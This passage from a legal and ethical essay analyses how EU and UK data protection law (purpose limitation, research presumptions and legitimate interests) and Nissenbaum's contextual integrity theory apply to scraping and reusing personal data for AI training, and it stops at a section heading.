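The first factor in Article 6(4) is any link between the old purpose and the new one. The forum collects posts so that people with depression can support each other, and a scraper wants them for a general-purpose model. A developer could reply that its model will also support people with depression. But by that reasoning, a model that discusses every subject would be linked to any data, and the Court had a more concrete link in mind. The man's conversation is a closer case, because the company collected it to answer him and now wants to use it to give him better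 answers. If the company is repairing a fault in the chatbot he uses, the facts are close to Digi's. If it is training next year's model, they are further from Digi's, because he doesn't need that model to draft his message.

The second factor is the context of collection, particularly the relationship between the person and the company. The ICO regards people's reasonable expectations at the time their data was first processed as a key factor when a developer reuses training data. It thinks the assessment may be easier for a company that deals directly with those people. The teacher has no relationship with the developer and may have written her post before chatbots existed. The man chose to use the chatbot and clicked a feedback button, so he has reason to expect that his click will be used. His brother has no relationship with the company and no reason to think it knows about his debts.

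The third factor is the nature of the data, especially whether it falls into a special category under Article 9. This counts heavily against using the teacher's post, which is about her mental health. The man's conversation is private, but it is about money, which is not one of the Article 9 categories.

The fourth factor is the possible consequences of the new use for the people in the data. This factor bears most directly on a model's values, but it leaves out most of their effects. If the model memorizes the teacher's post and repeats it to a stranger, that is a consequence for her. If her post and thousands like it make the model gloomier with everyone who mentions feeling low, the consequence falls on the model's users, whom Article 6(4) does not require the developer to consider unless they are also in the data. A developer could therefore do well on this factor with a model that treats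 people badly, as long as it does not single out those who wrote the training text.

The fifth factor is safeguards, such as encryption and pseudonymization (replacing names and other direct identifiers so that nobody can identify a person without extra information). A developer can strip out usernames and addresses, filter out the most sensitive passages and test whether the model repeats its training data. These measures protect the teacher but probably have little effect on what the model learns from her. Under the test, a developer therefore gets credit for precautions that barely reduce its control over the model's behavior.

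The Working Party wanted companies to assess all the relevant circumstances when deciding whether a reuse is compatible. Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, a law firm's note on the Digi case, suggests that satisfying even one factor may be sufficient. That seems too generous, because a company could then make any reuse compatible by encrypting the data. Taking all the circumstances together, training on the teacher's post is probably incompatible with the forum's purpose. Fine-tuning on the man's rating and his side of the conversation is probably compatible if the company stays close to the aim of improving the service he uses. The passages about his brother are harder to defend, and the company would do best to cut them.

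A company can often avoid the test with its own users' data, because it is allowed to collect data for several purposes at once. It could tell the man before he types anything that it will use conversations both to answer him and to train models. Training would then be an original purpose, so the company would still need a legal basis for it but would not have to justify a change of purpose. With first-party data, the test therefore matters most for old archives, such as photographs, messages and reviews that a company gathered before it thought of training a model on them.

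### The presumption in favor of research

The GDPR presumes that scientific research is compatible with the original purpose, so a company reusing data for research does not need to go through the compatibility test in Article 6(4). The EDPB (2026) confirmed this in draft guidelines published in April. The company still needs a legal basis and suitable safeguards, and for special category data it needs one of the exceptions in Article 9. But the public value of research "carries significant weight" when the company argues that its legitimate interests prevail.

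A presumption this useful invites companies to describe whatever they do as research, so the draft lists six signs of the real thing:

- a methodical approach
- ethical standards
- results that others can check
- independent and qualified researchers
- the aim of adding to society's general knowledge and wellbeing
- the potential to contribute something new

Work that shows all six is presumed to be research. If any are missing, the company has to justify calling it research. A business may employ the researchers and profit from the results.

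In one of the draft's examples, an imaginary start-up works with a university to study bias in generative AI, submits its plan to an ethics board, and publishes a peer-reviewed paper. The EDPB counts this as research even though the start-up can also use the findings commercially. In another example, a retailer analyzes its customers' shopping habits to guide its marketing and shares the results with nobody, and the EDPB does not count that as research.

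Training a commercial model falls between these. The staff are highly qualified and test hypotheses, but if the company keeps its data and methods secret and mainly aims to make a product, the work lacks at least two of the signs. Published experiments on how training data shape a model's values would have a much better claim to count as research. Under the draft, a scientist studying how people's posts affect a model's character may therefore have easier access to those posts than a company that wants to apply the finding.

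The presumption of compatibility covers reuse for research, but data collected for research and reused for something else must pass the ordinary compatibility test. The EDPB's *Scientific research* (2026), a short summary of the draft, gives the example of an institute that collects social media posts to study a dialect and then uses them to develop a spelling app. The institute can skip the test only because the app is itself part of a research project. It would have to do the test before training a commercial chatbot on the same posts. TMF (2026), a German medical research association, is more cautious than the EDPB and recommends an Article 6(4) assessment, where appropriate, even for research.

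A developer might instead rely on the related presumption for statistics, since a language model is in some sense a statistical summary of its training text, but this argument is weak for any model that has memorized a lot of that text. The GDPR's preamble describes the result of statistical processing as aggregate data that no longer count as personal and are not used to make decisions about particular people. Some models can reproduce passages about identifiable people, and the EDPB says that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous.

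### Whether the test binds a scraper

The forum collected the teacher's post, but the developer that scrapes it is a different company with its own purpose from the start. It is unclear whether the developer is reusing data collected for another purpose or collecting data for a new one. If it is reusing the data, it has to show that training is compatible with running a support forum, and it will probably fail. If it is collecting the data for a new purpose, training is that purpose, so the use matches by definition.

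*Secondary use of Personal Health Data* (Becker et al., 2024) points out that the GDPR never explicitly defines "further processing". Article 5(1)(b) also does not specify whether the organization that collects the data and the one that further processes it have to be the same.

In its 2013 opinion, the Working Party seemed to think that the original purpose still limits how data can be used after another organization obtains it. In the opinion's closest example to scraping a support forum, people had recommended an alternative medical practitioner online and described their illnesses. A company selling vitamin supplements crawled these testimonials and used them in its marketing. The Working Party considered this use likely to be incompatible with the original purpose.

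Data Protector answered that the example did not work under UK law at the time. The vitamin company had both obtained and used the testimonials for marketing, so there was no change of purpose to test.

A task force of 1+MG, a European genomics initiative, later developed this answer into a full theory in *Secondary Use of Data and Further Processing Under the GDPR*. It read "collection" as covering data from any source, so each new organization in a chain collects the data afresh, and each collection provides a "reset". The organization that passes the data on must still take the compatibility test, because disclosing the data is itself a further use. The task force advised that organization to sign a contract that defines the recipient's purpose as narrowly as possible.

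This makes good sense for hospitals sharing genomes, because the hospital knows why its patients gave samples, decides who receives them, and can refuse. Scraping involves no such decision by the forum, which shows posts to the public as a matter of course and may not know that they have been scraped. If the scraping counts as a new collection and the forum hasn't changed how it uses the posts, nobody ever compares the teacher's purpose in posting with the developer's purpose in training.

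The reset reading also has the awkward consequence that licensing data would face a stricter test than copying it without permission. If the forum sells its archive to a developer, the sale is a new use by the forum, which must show that it is compatible with helping people who are depressed. No one has to show this if the developer copies the same archive without asking.

The rival reading, that the original purpose binds every later holder, would close this gap. But almost nobody who wrote on the public web before about 2020 did so to train a language model, so it would also make it unlawful to include most of the personal data in a pretraining corpus unless the author had consented or legislation allowed it. Developers could not rely on a balancing of interests instead, since the Working Party held that a new legal basis does not cure an incompatible use. They would have to pretrain on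 licensed, anonymous or synthetic text. That would change the range of human character from which a model learns, and so could affect its values more than any other part of purpose limitation.

This stricter reading has some official support, but not much. The National Law Review reports that the French regulator treats a contractor that reuses a client's data for its own ends as a controller, which must check that its purpose is compatible with the original one. But a contractor already holds the data on the client's behalf, so its position is not quite the same as that of an outsider that scrapes it. The EDPB's draft on research says that when one organization passes data to another for research, neither needs to carry out the compatibility test. Mentioning the recipient would be odd if recipients never had to carry out the test, though it may just be careful drafting.

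The Court of Justice has not decided the point either. Digi had collected its customers' data itself. In another case, summarized in Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, Judgment of 2 March 2023, C-268/21, Norra Stockholm Bygg*, a party to a Swedish lawsuit had to produce a staff register kept for tax inspections. The Court examined this as a change of purpose, but the change arose from court proceedings governed by national law, not from an outsider taking the register.

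The EDPB has twice had the chance to settle this question for AI and has not done so. Paragraph 17 of Opinion 28/2024 lists the compatibility of purposes among the subjects the opinion does not analyze. It says only that Article 6(4) "may be relevant" to developing and deploying models, and that national authorities should assess whether it applies. The 2026 draft guidelines on scraping would have been the natural place to return to the question, but they give purpose limitation a single paragraph. That paragraph restates the rule and, for further considerations, refers readers back to Opinion 28/2024, which did not analyze compatibility. The footnote cites the opinion's passage on how precisely a developer must describe its purpose.

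Regulators nevertheless seem to work with something like the reset reading. Both the ICO and the EDPB have written at length about when legitimate interests can justify scraping for AI, which would be largely pointless if the scraping were incompatible from the outset. Under the draft on scraping, a company that scrapes a dataset and a developer that later trains on it are also responsible, in principle, for separate processing, each with its own objectives. This is an inference from what regulators spend their time on, and the EDPB expressly left the question open, so a national authority or a court could still reject that reading.

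Even on the reset reading, the developer's own purpose binds it from then on. A company that scraped the web to build a search index and then wants to train a chatbot on the same pages has changed its purpose and must apply the compatibility test. When a developer uses one training set for two models, the ICO asks whether training the second is compatible with the purpose for which the developer collected the data. Compatibility is easier to show if the developer states at the start that it is collecting data to train a series of models, provided the statement is not so broad that it fails the specification requirement.

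### The UK's changes in 2025

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 settled much of the law on reusing data. Under the Act, the purpose that counts is the one for which the controller itself collected the data, so the purpose resets when a new controller collects it. A developer that scrapes a teacher's online post to train a model, and then trains the model, has not changed its purpose.

The Act also moved the compatibility test from Article 6(4) to a new Article 8A. The five factors are largely unchanged, and the main addition is a list of uses that automatically count as compatible. These include uses to which the person has consented, research and statistics with appropriate safeguards, and a set of public interest purposes such as responding to emergencies, detecting crime and protecting vulnerable people. Training AI models is not one of the public interest purposes, though ministers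 can add to them by regulation. A company that collected data on the basis of consent will generally need fresh consent before using that data for a new purpose.

The Act's definition of research may matter more to developers than the list does. UK law now treats research as scientific if it "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether or not it is commercial, and expressly includes technological development that fits that description. The criteria in the EDPB's draft include independence, openness and a public aim. A company that wants to fine-tune an experimental model on old customer conversations would therefore have a better chance of calling that research in the UK than in the EU. It would still have to explain why the work is science and not ordinary product development, and the Act does not define the boundary between them.

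## Why "publicly available" does not settle the matter

Developers who scrape the web usually defend it by saying that the data was public, and seldom by using the compatibility test. Solove and Hartzog (2025), in *The Great Scrape*, call the public-data defense the most common one for scraping, and OpenAI is among the companies that have used it. If the defense works, purpose limitation hardly matters for pretraining, because the teacher gave up any say over her post about depression when she put it on a public page.

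The "publicly available" defense combines a moral claim with a legal one. The moral claim, that people have no privacy interest in what they have shown to everyone, is weak. The legal claim, that data protection statutes exempt such data, is largely true in California but false in the European Union.

### Privacy in public

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum challenged the moral claim in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age* (1998). One of her main examples is Lotus Marketplace: Households, a CD-ROM database that the software company Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax announced in April 1990. It was to list the addresses, incomes and likely purchases of about 120 million people in the United States. About 30,000 people wrote to protest, and the companies canceled it in January 1991. Their executives still insisted that it would not have violated anyone's privacy, because it drew only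 on the public domain and contained nothing intimate.

Nissenbaum calls this the "knock-down" argument because so many philosophers and judges had found it conclusive. If you walk downtown in a red sweater, you can't expect passers-by to look away, forget the color or keep quiet about it. A rule that made them do so would restrict their freedom for the sake of a trivial fact. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly about household garbage, holding that people who leave their trash out for strangers to take have no reasonable expectation of privacy in it.

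She answers that the argument is unclear about what people have agreed to. Shoppers in a supermarket accept that other shoppers will see what is in their carts, but not that someone will record the contents, sell the record and use it to model their behavior. Letting people observe something is different from giving up control over it. Copyright law already recognizes this difference, since an author can publish a book without letting everyone reprint it.

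She also argues that computers have made exposure more harmful. Hundreds of people used to see someone in public without any of them taking notice. Now a company can collect scattered observations, keep them indefinitely and combine them into a profile that reveals much more than any single observation. Solove and Hartzog describe a case in which the Supreme Court accepted a similar argument. Reporters wanted the FBI's compilations of people's criminal histories and argued that the underlying records were already public. The Court saw a "vast difference" between files scattered across courthouses and police stations and a computerized summary in one place.

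The point about profiles mostly doesn't apply to AI training, because a developer combines the teacher's post with other people's writing, not with other facts about her. The distinction between observation and control applies directly, because she let people read her post and the developer is doing something else with it. But that shows only that the developer needs further justification. To say what would justify the use, we need an account of which uses are appropriate, and Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity is an attempt at one.

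### Contextual integrity

According to the theory of contextual integrity, people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and a flow of information respects privacy if it follows those norms. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) builds on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that society consists of distinct spheres, each with its own principles of justice. It distinguishes norms about what is appropriate to reveal in a setting from norms about how that information may be passed on. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example of medicine, where it is appropriate to share details of your physical condition but not your salary.

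Her book *Privacy in Context* (2010) develops this into a method with five parameters. To describe a flow, an analyst has to identify:

- the subject, whom the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information moves

Confidentiality, consent, need, legal compulsion, sale and reciprocity are all transmission principles. Changing a single parameter can make a flow of information wrong. If a priest repeats a confession to a neighbor, the subject and the information stay the same, but the recipient is new and the priest has broken confidence.

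The analyst compares the new practice with the norms of the setting. Any departure counts as a prima facie violation, meaning there is a presumption against it. Because this presumption alone would condemn every useful innovation, the analyst then asks whether the new practice is morally better than the old one. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, lists three considerations: the interests of the people affected, general values such as autonomy and fairness, and the aims of the setting itself. For example, doctors who report certain infectious diseases to public health officials break their patients' confidence, but the practice serves the aims of health care.

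Some information flows are so new that no norm covers them. *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's current guide to the method, calls this a "lacuna" and requires the same evaluation as for a flow that breaches a norm. Only flows that conform to existing norms need no evaluation.

Contextual integrity resembles purpose limitation. The difference is that under contextual integrity, the aims of the support forum still matter after the post is copied elsewhere, whereas on the reset reading of the GDPR, only the developer's own purpose counts.

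### The forum post and its recipients

When someone reads the teacher's post, the teacher is both the subject and the sender. Anyone could be a recipient, but most are probably people with depression and those close to them. The type of information is her mental health, along with the fact that she is hiding it from her school. The transmission principle is harder to state because nobody wrote it down. It is probably a kind of reciprocity, in which members confide in people who confide in them and don't carry what they read into each other's daily lives. If her principal found the post and brought it up at a staff meeting, members would regard that as a breach, even though anyone, including the principal, can read the page. Nissenbaum quotes a similar case from the philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman, of a woman who is active in the gay pride movement in San Francisco but private about her sexuality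 with her family and coworkers in Sacramento.

With a search engine, the subject and the type of information stay the same, but the sender is now the forum's server, and the recipients are the search company and then anyone whose query matches the post. The transmission principle is roughly what the forum's robots.txt file says, which lists the pages crawlers should avoid and which many crawlers follow voluntarily. This is a prima facie breach, but it is fairly easy to justify at the second step. As Solove and Hartzog point out, many websites welcome search crawlers because they want to be found, and a support forum needs people to find it before it can help them. But a search for the teacher herself does nothing for the forum's aims, and it could lead a parent at her school to the post.

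In a training corpus, the teacher is still the subject, though the developer has no interest in her. The sender is the forum's server or a firm that sells scraped data, and the recipient is an AI company. The words are the same, but the developer wants them as a sample of how people write when they are depressed. The transmission principle changes most. The exchange is no longer reciprocal, because she gets no support and the forum gets no visitors. She also can't delete her post from the corpus, as she can from the forum. Training is therefore a prima facie breach too.

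It is much less clear whether training passes the second step. A model that has learned from thousands of such posts may respond better to someone who is depressed and would never join a forum. But members who know that AI companies copy their posts may write less openly, or leave. Nissenbaum makes this argument about patients, who may lie to their doctors or avoid them if they worry about where the information will go. A good chatbot might also draw away the people who would have answered the teacher. The balance depends on the size of these effects, which is an empirical question.

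Under contextual integrity, whether the developer should have used this forum's posts also depends on how the resulting model treats people in distress. A patient model arguably continues what the members were doing for each other, while a brusque one uses their confidences in a way that works against it. This difference has no bearing on the GDPR's compatibility test for purpose limitation. Nobody can be sure how the model will behave, however, until the developer has already trained it on the posts.

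### The case against scraping

Solove and Hartzog also start from the idea that people's expectations depend on the setting, and they use it to argue against scraping in general. They find that scraping conflicts with nearly all of the fair information principles that descend from the HEW committee's 1973 report. Scrapers gather data indiscriminately, without asking permission, telling people what they collect, or specifying a purpose. They also face none of the limits on use that a company usually has to accept when it obtains the same data by contract.

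They also argue that "publicly available" is not a coherent category. It can describe how exposed or widely known something is, refer to an official designation, as with public records, or simply mean "not private". In the last case, a scraper who calls a post public is assuming the point in dispute. None of these meanings settles whether the teacher's post may be used. The post is accessible, but probably few people have read it, and no authority has designated it for general use.

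Many people who post online rely on few others seeing their posts, even though anyone could. Xiao writes in *Bad Bots* that they post in an environment of obscurity and trust. Solove and Hartzog see further evidence in the demand for edit and delete buttons, which people would not need if they meant to publish to everyone forever.

A developer who took this seriously could train only on text written for the general public, such as newspaper articles, encyclopedias and government reports. That would exclude support forums, many personal blogs and much of social media.

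Paying the forum for its archive would not answer the objection. Solove and Hartzog complain that licensing deals between AI companies and publishers leave out the people whose data is being licensed. In Nissenbaum's terms, sale becomes the transmission principle, and members of a support forum might like that even less than scraping.

Solove and Hartzog do not want to ban scraping, because web search, journalism and research depend on it. They want the law to require a legitimate basis for scraping, encourage it when it serves the public interest, and restrict harmful or risky uses. They also propose treating the scraping of personal data as surveillance, which they define as systematic attention to personal details in order to influence, manage, protect or direct people. That definition fits Clearview AI, which scraped billions of photographs for facial recognition, much better than it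 fits pretraining. They note that AI companies need information about how people react and express themselves. But a company training a language model wants to know this about people in general, so it could usually replace one teacher's post with another's.

### Objections to contextual integrity

Norms may have already changed, since many people who post today know that AI companies scrape the web, and one could say that they post on those terms. In 1998, Nissenbaum recognized that surveillance in general could become acceptable in this way, just by becoming common. In a case about a police officer who spotted what looked like marijuana plants from a helicopter, for example, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor had reasoned that people cannot expect privacy from altitudes at which the public regularly flies. Nissenbaum concluded that at least some norms must protect something more than convention,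 such as people's ability to decide who knows what about them.

That reply is harder to use with the current version of the method, which does not evaluate a flow that conforms to existing norms. If scraping for AI became the norm, the analysis would end there, and developers would have gained permission simply by continuing to scrape. Nissenbaum grants that critics may see entrenched practices as simply the ones that suit the powerful. Still, the objection applies only to recent posts. Someone who wrote on a forum in 2009 did not accept a norm that emerged more than a decade later. People can also know about a practice without accepting it, as the 30,000 who wrote to protest against the Lotus database showed.

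A more technical difficulty is that training may not be a flow, which Nissenbaum defines as the passage of information from one party to another. Copying the teacher's post to a developer's servers is a flow, and so is any model output that repeats the post to a user. But adjusting the model's parameters, the step that shapes its dispositions, is not obviously a flow, because nobody learns anything about the teacher at that point.

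The gap is wider with first-party data. The man who asked a chatbot how to refuse his brother a loan sent his message to the company, as he intended. When the company later trains on the message, no one new receives it, so the five parameters may not change at all. Purpose limitation still applies, as it did to Digi's test database, so the law covers more here than the theory does.

Nissenbaum may yet add a parameter for use to contextual integrity. Her collaborator Anupam Datta has urged her to do so, and by 2019 she was "increasingly persuaded", partly because a company can acquire data by taking over the company that holds it. Contextual integrity would then look a lot like purpose limitation, except that the purpose would come from the setting rather than the controller.

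Norms are also hard to find for a corpus of billions of pages. Nissenbaum wants analysts to specify all five parameters and allows shortcuts mainly in contained settings, such as a hospital's access control system. People may also disagree about what the setting is. The forum's members see it as a support group, but its owner may see it as an advertising business. Nissenbaum warned in a 2011 article against treating the internet as mainly commercial, but the owner could reasonably reply that this particular website is. The second step also leaves room for disagreement, because the theory does not rank the values it lists. Two judges could apply the method faithfully and reach opposite results if one cared most about autonomy and the other about the benefits of new technology.

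This problem is serious, but researchers can make some progress by asking people. Nissenbaum cites two large studies she conducted with Kirsten Martin, which used short scenarios to test people's privacy expectations and found that participants were sensitive to all five parameters. A developer could commission a similar survey for each broad type of website, then make a single decision about all health forums, for example. The result would be crude, but decisions about whole categories of text are the kind that could change a model's dispositions.

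Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, give some reason for caution about using a language model to sort appropriate data flows from inappropriate ones. They reviewed work that applies contextual integrity to language models and argue that it neglects the theory's fundamental tenets, which could lead to wrong conclusions and flawed designs. They also think that researchers overlook basic experimental problems, such as a model's sensitivity to prompt wording. If a model's classification of a flow changes with the wording, the model is not a reliable guide to anybody's norms. Even a model that never reveals a secret to the wrong person may have been trained on data that its developer should not have taken.

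### How statutes treat public data

Contextual integrity is not a legal rule, and a developer is free to ignore it unless a statute imposes similar limits. According to a joint statement by data protection commissioners from the United Kingdom, Australia, Argentina and elsewhere, which Solove and Hartzog cite, most jurisdictions apply their privacy laws to publicly accessible personal information. But these laws differ widely in what they exempt.

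| Law | Treatment of public data | The teacher's post |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | No general exemption. The ban on processing special category data has an exception for data the person has "manifestly made public". | Inside the law |
| California: Consumer Privacy Act | Excludes public data, including what a business reasonably believes the person made available to the general public, but not biometric data collected without the person's knowledge. | Probably outside |
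| Colorado: Privacy Act | Excludes government records and what the person made available to the general public. | Probably outside |
| Connecticut: Data Privacy Act | Has a similar exclusion to Colorado's, but also covers data that the media have disseminated. | Probably outside |
| India: Digital Personal Data Protection Act | Excludes what people make public themselves, and what others publish under a legal duty. | Outside |
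| Canada: PIPEDA, the federal private-sector law | Waives consent only for listed kinds of public data, such as telephone directories, court records and certain publications. | Probably inside |
| Brazil: General Data Protection Law | Covers public data. Under Article 7, users must consider the purpose, good faith and public interest that justified making it available. | Inside |

The American exclusions matter because several states have their own purpose limitation rules. California bars a business from processing data in ways incompatible with the purpose of collection, and Virginia requires consent for purposes inconsistent with the ones a company has disclosed. California's rule doesn't apply to data that falls outside the statute, so "publicly available" comes close to settling the matter there for a post that its author put on an open page.

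Public availability does not settle the matter for the whole web, even in the United States. Colorado's exclusion, like India's, depends partly on who published the information. If another forum member mentioned the teacher's illness and the name of her school in a reply, the teacher did not make that information public, and a crawler cannot reliably distinguish it from what she posted herself. Solove and Hartzog quote a privacy lawyer, David Zetoony, who thinks that most privacy statutes would not treat everything accessible on the internet as publicly available. They also commend a California bill that would have excluded data gathered by "automated mass data extraction techniques" from the state's exemption. The bill would have brought most pretraining data back within the statute without affecting someone who reads a page and takes notes.

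Canada's exception for public information covers only the categories listed in a regulation, so Solove and Hartzog oversimplify when they count Canada among the countries that exclude such information. Some of those categories also carry a purpose limit. A company may use a court record or a public registry without consent only if the use relates directly to the reason the information appears there, and training a chatbot would seldom meet that condition.

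Brazil's Article 7 is the closest of these rules to contextual integrity, because it requires anyone who reuses the data to consider why it was published. A developer who scraped the teacher's forum would have to consider what the forum was for. The article still permits new purposes if they are legitimate and specific and the developer preserves the person's rights. A developer in Brazil would therefore face much the same argument as in Europe over whether "training a general-purpose model" is specific enough.

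A corpus scraped from the whole web contains posts that fall under all of these laws, and a pseudonymous post in English often doesn't show where its author lives. A developer subject to both the GDPR and California law can treat Californians' posts as free to use only if it can identify them. Otherwise it has to apply the European rules to the entire corpus or accept the risk of breaking them.

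## How European law weighs scraping against people's expectations

A developer that scrapes personal data in Europe needs one of the GDPR's six legal bases, and in practice only legitimate interests (Article 6(1)(f)) is available. The developer has no contract with the people who wrote the pages, and it can't get their consent because it has no relationship with them and usually no way to reach them. The EDPB's July 2026 draft guidelines on scraping therefore concentrate on legitimate interests.

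Most of the legal limits on a scraped corpus come from the legitimate interests basis, not from purpose limitation. If the scraper's own purpose is the one that counts, purpose limitation only requires it to state that purpose and keep to it. To rely on legitimate interests, the scraper must also show that it needs the data and that people's rights do not outweigh its reasons for using the data. The draft has one paragraph on purpose limitation and two dozen on the legal basis.

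The test for relying on legitimate interests is the same in every industry. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), finalized in November, a controller must pursue a legitimate interest and need the personal data for it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not take precedence. The controller has to assess and document all of this before it starts processing the data. A developer therefore does the weighing itself, and a regulator may see the result only if it later investigates.

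### The interest

An interest is the benefit that a company or someone else gets from the processing, and it is broader than a purpose. If a company scrapes the web to train a chatbot, the training is its purpose and having a chatbot to sell is its interest. The interest must be lawful, clearly articulated, and real, not speculative. The EDPB has accepted that developing a conversational agent, detecting fraud and improving the detection of security threats may all qualify.

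A general-purpose model is probably not too speculative just because its developer doesn't know what customers will do with it. The EDPB takes much the same approach here as it does to stating a purpose. The developer should describe the objective of the development, such as whether it is commercial or scientific.

A developer can fail this step if its aim is unlawful. The EDPB refers here to a statement by regulators about AI-generated intimate images of real people made without their consent, so a company that scraped photographs to build a tool for making such images could not rely on legitimate interests. If the aim is lawful, the kind of model doesn't matter at this step, so selling a rude chatbot is as legitimate an interest as selling a polite one.

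### Necessity and synthetic data

Scraped text helps to train a language model, so the second step depends on whether the developer could train it as effectively in a less intrusive way. The EDPB suggests collecting less data, using pseudonymized data, or using synthetic data.

On necessity, the EDPB distinguishes targeted scraping, such as collecting only pages in a certain language, from untargeted scraping, in which a crawler follows every link it finds. It says narrower criteria "may be crucial" to showing necessity. The EDPB also accepts that data minimization does not prohibit training on large datasets, so a developer can keep a corpus of trillions of tokens if it can explain why it needs each broad kind of text.

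Developers will find it harder to argue against pseudonymization. A model probably learns much the same attitudes from the teacher's post about her depression whether or not her username and town are attached. If so, the developer doesn't need those details and should remove them. The argument is weaker for public figures, because people expect a chatbot to know who the president of France is.

The advice is that before scraping, a developer should consider using synthetic data instead of personal data. During and after collection, it should replace some or all of the real data with synthetic data where feasible. The duty to consider synthetic data becomes a duty to use it only if it would work equally well.

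Synthetic documents may be able to replace scraped data for teaching a model a specific disposition, judging by the experiments of Tice and colleagues and of Kutasov and colleagues. These experiments are much weaker evidence that synthetic documents could replace scraped data for pretraining as a whole, because the researchers added them to ordinary web text rather than replacing it. The advice to use synthetic text is also somewhat circular, because the model that writes it has usually learned to write from scraped pages, so the personal data were still used, one step earlier.

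### What goes into the balance

Companies most often fail the third step, the balancing test, according to marketing news site PPC Land's account of an EDPB review of past cases.

The EDPB lists keeping control over one's own data among the individual's interests. Its example is data that someone published on a website for a certain purpose and that a developer then scraped for AI training without the person's knowledge or against their wishes. Even if purpose limitation does not require the developer to show that training is compatible with the purpose of a support forum, the developer must still take into account that people posted there for support. This is one consideration among several, whereas an incompatible purpose would make the use unlawful.

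The EDPB also worries about a "chilling effect," in which people who feel watched may censor themselves. Part of its concern is that someone could use a model, especially one connected to web search, to identify people who meant to post anonymously.

Other considerations are how sensitive the data are, how many people they concern, and how indiscriminately the developer collects them. The large scale of collection that pretraining depends on therefore counts against the developer, as does the difficulty of deleting personal data from a trained model.

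The model's effects on its users are mostly missing from the individual's side of the balance, as they are from the compatibility test. They could count on the developer's side, however, because Article 6(1)(f) covers the interests of third parties as well as the controller's. A developer with good evidence that its model helps people in distress could argue that those people have an interest in the training. This is one of the few points in the GDPR where a model's dispositions might affect whether its training was lawful. It favors developers of good models but does little to restrain developers of bad ones, who can still cite their commercial interest.

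If the balance goes against the developer, the developer can try to change the result with mitigating measures, which must go beyond what the GDPR already requires. The EDPB does not apply this distinction very strictly, because its list of mitigating measures includes excluding certain sources, which it also recommends as a way to comply with data minimization.

### Reasonable expectations and robots.txt

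People's reasonable expectations are an important part of the balance. The EDPB accepts that people may be aware that others can collect and reuse what they post, but not that they always expect this for every purpose, company and type of data, although developers often argue that everyone now knows about scraping. A developer also cannot create the expectation just by publishing a privacy notice.

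The EDPB asks developers to consider:

- the nature of the website, such as a social network or a forum
- how public the post is, and whether the person made it public themselves
- any restrictions the website places on scraping
- the relationship, if any, between the person and the developer
- who the person is, for example a child or a public figure

These factors overlap with the parameters of contextual integrity, although the EDPB gives more weight to openness than Nissenbaum does. It says that people who make data visible to everyone are generally more likely to expect others to process it.

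Two of the EDPB's examples show that what people can reasonably expect can depend on how a website treats scraping. In Example 4, a person uploads data to a freely accessible platform that does not prohibit scraping and tells its users that scraping is possible. The EDPB concludes that they can reasonably expect others to scrape the data to develop AI. In Example 5, the platform blocks crawlers with a robots.txt file and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to block bots) and says it does not allow AI development with its users' data, so the EDPB concludes that those users cannot reasonably expect scraping for AI.

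Most of the web falls between these examples. A typical old forum neither forbids scraping nor warns its members about it, and the EDPB gives no example of that case. Example 4 also covers only the person who uploads the data. If the man who refused his brother a loan had posted about it on a platform like the one in Example 4, the warning would have reached him but not his brother.

Under the draft, developers should exclude websites that clearly oppose scraping through measures such as a robots.txt file, even though the file isn't a contract and crawlers can ignore it. The draft also treats people who know that a website has such measures as less likely to expect scraping. The absence of a robots.txt file does not mean that anyone has consented.

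The EDPB puts the exclusion of websites that object to scraping under data minimization, which is odd because a website's objection doesn't affect whether a developer needs the text. The exclusion fits better under users' expectations, but only if users know about the block, and very few people read a robots.txt file. The file also reflects the wishes of the website's owner, not necessarily those of its users. An owner may block crawlers to sell the archive to an AI company, or allow them even though members would object. Still, the rule is practical because a crawler can check robots.txt automatically but can't ask every user what they expected.

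### The voice tool and the text model

In Example 6, a company collects many publicly available voice recordings to build and sell a tool that generates voices. It takes no additional measures to protect the recordings or prevent misuse. The EDPB says the company cannot rely on legitimate interests.

In Example 7, the EDPB says that the balancing test "may generally be considered as met" for a company building a generative AI system for text. The company uses only freely accessible sources in which people have manifestly made the content public, and it leaves out copyrighted work whose owners have objected to mining. It limits memorization, restricts problematic outputs, helps people exercise their rights where it can reidentify them, and lists its sources in a public privacy policy.

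The examples differ in both the type of data and the safeguards, so they don't show which decides the outcome. A voice is tied to one person in a way that a sentence usually isn't, and a cloned voice can be used to defraud that person's family. But the EDPB's wording emphasizes the missing safeguards, so a voice company that took safeguards seriously might pass.

Restricting problematic outputs, by technical means or by contract, is a safeguard that acts on the model's behavior. For instance, a developer that trains its model to refuse to imitate a private individual improves its legal position on the data it used. The restriction would presumably have to protect the people in the data to count for much, so making a model more patient probably would not help the developer's case.

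Example 7 is also much stricter than it first appears. A newspaper article about a living person is personal data, but usually a journalist published it, not the person. A developer that followed the example literally would use only what people had made public about themselves, and would have to give up most journalism and much recent history. The example describes conditions that clearly suffice, not the minimum required, so a developer can still include such articles but has to justify doing so itself.

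### What developers are told to leave out

The practical effect of the assessment is mainly a list of exclusions. The EDPB presents some as things a developer should do to comply with data minimization, and others as measures that can help it pass the balancing test. Together they cover:

- websites that clearly oppose scraping, for example through robots.txt or a CAPTCHA
- websites and social networks used mainly by minors
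- pages that are accessible only after logging in
- sources whose subject matter is particularly sensitive
- categories such as bank transactions and location data, where the developer doesn't need them and can separate them out
- data that people do not realize is accessible, such as extra details a social network sends to a scraper but does not show to ordinary users
- publications that could expose particular people to abuse, prejudice or physical harm
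- items with a recognizable format, such as phone numbers and social security numbers

The last item removes only identifiers, while the others remove whole pages or websites and so are more likely to affect what a model learns about people. The EDPB also suggests limiting collection by date and offering an opt-out list that people can join before scraping begins. To use such a list, the teacher would have to tell an AI company which posts on a depression forum are hers.

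### Sensitive data and the search engine ruling

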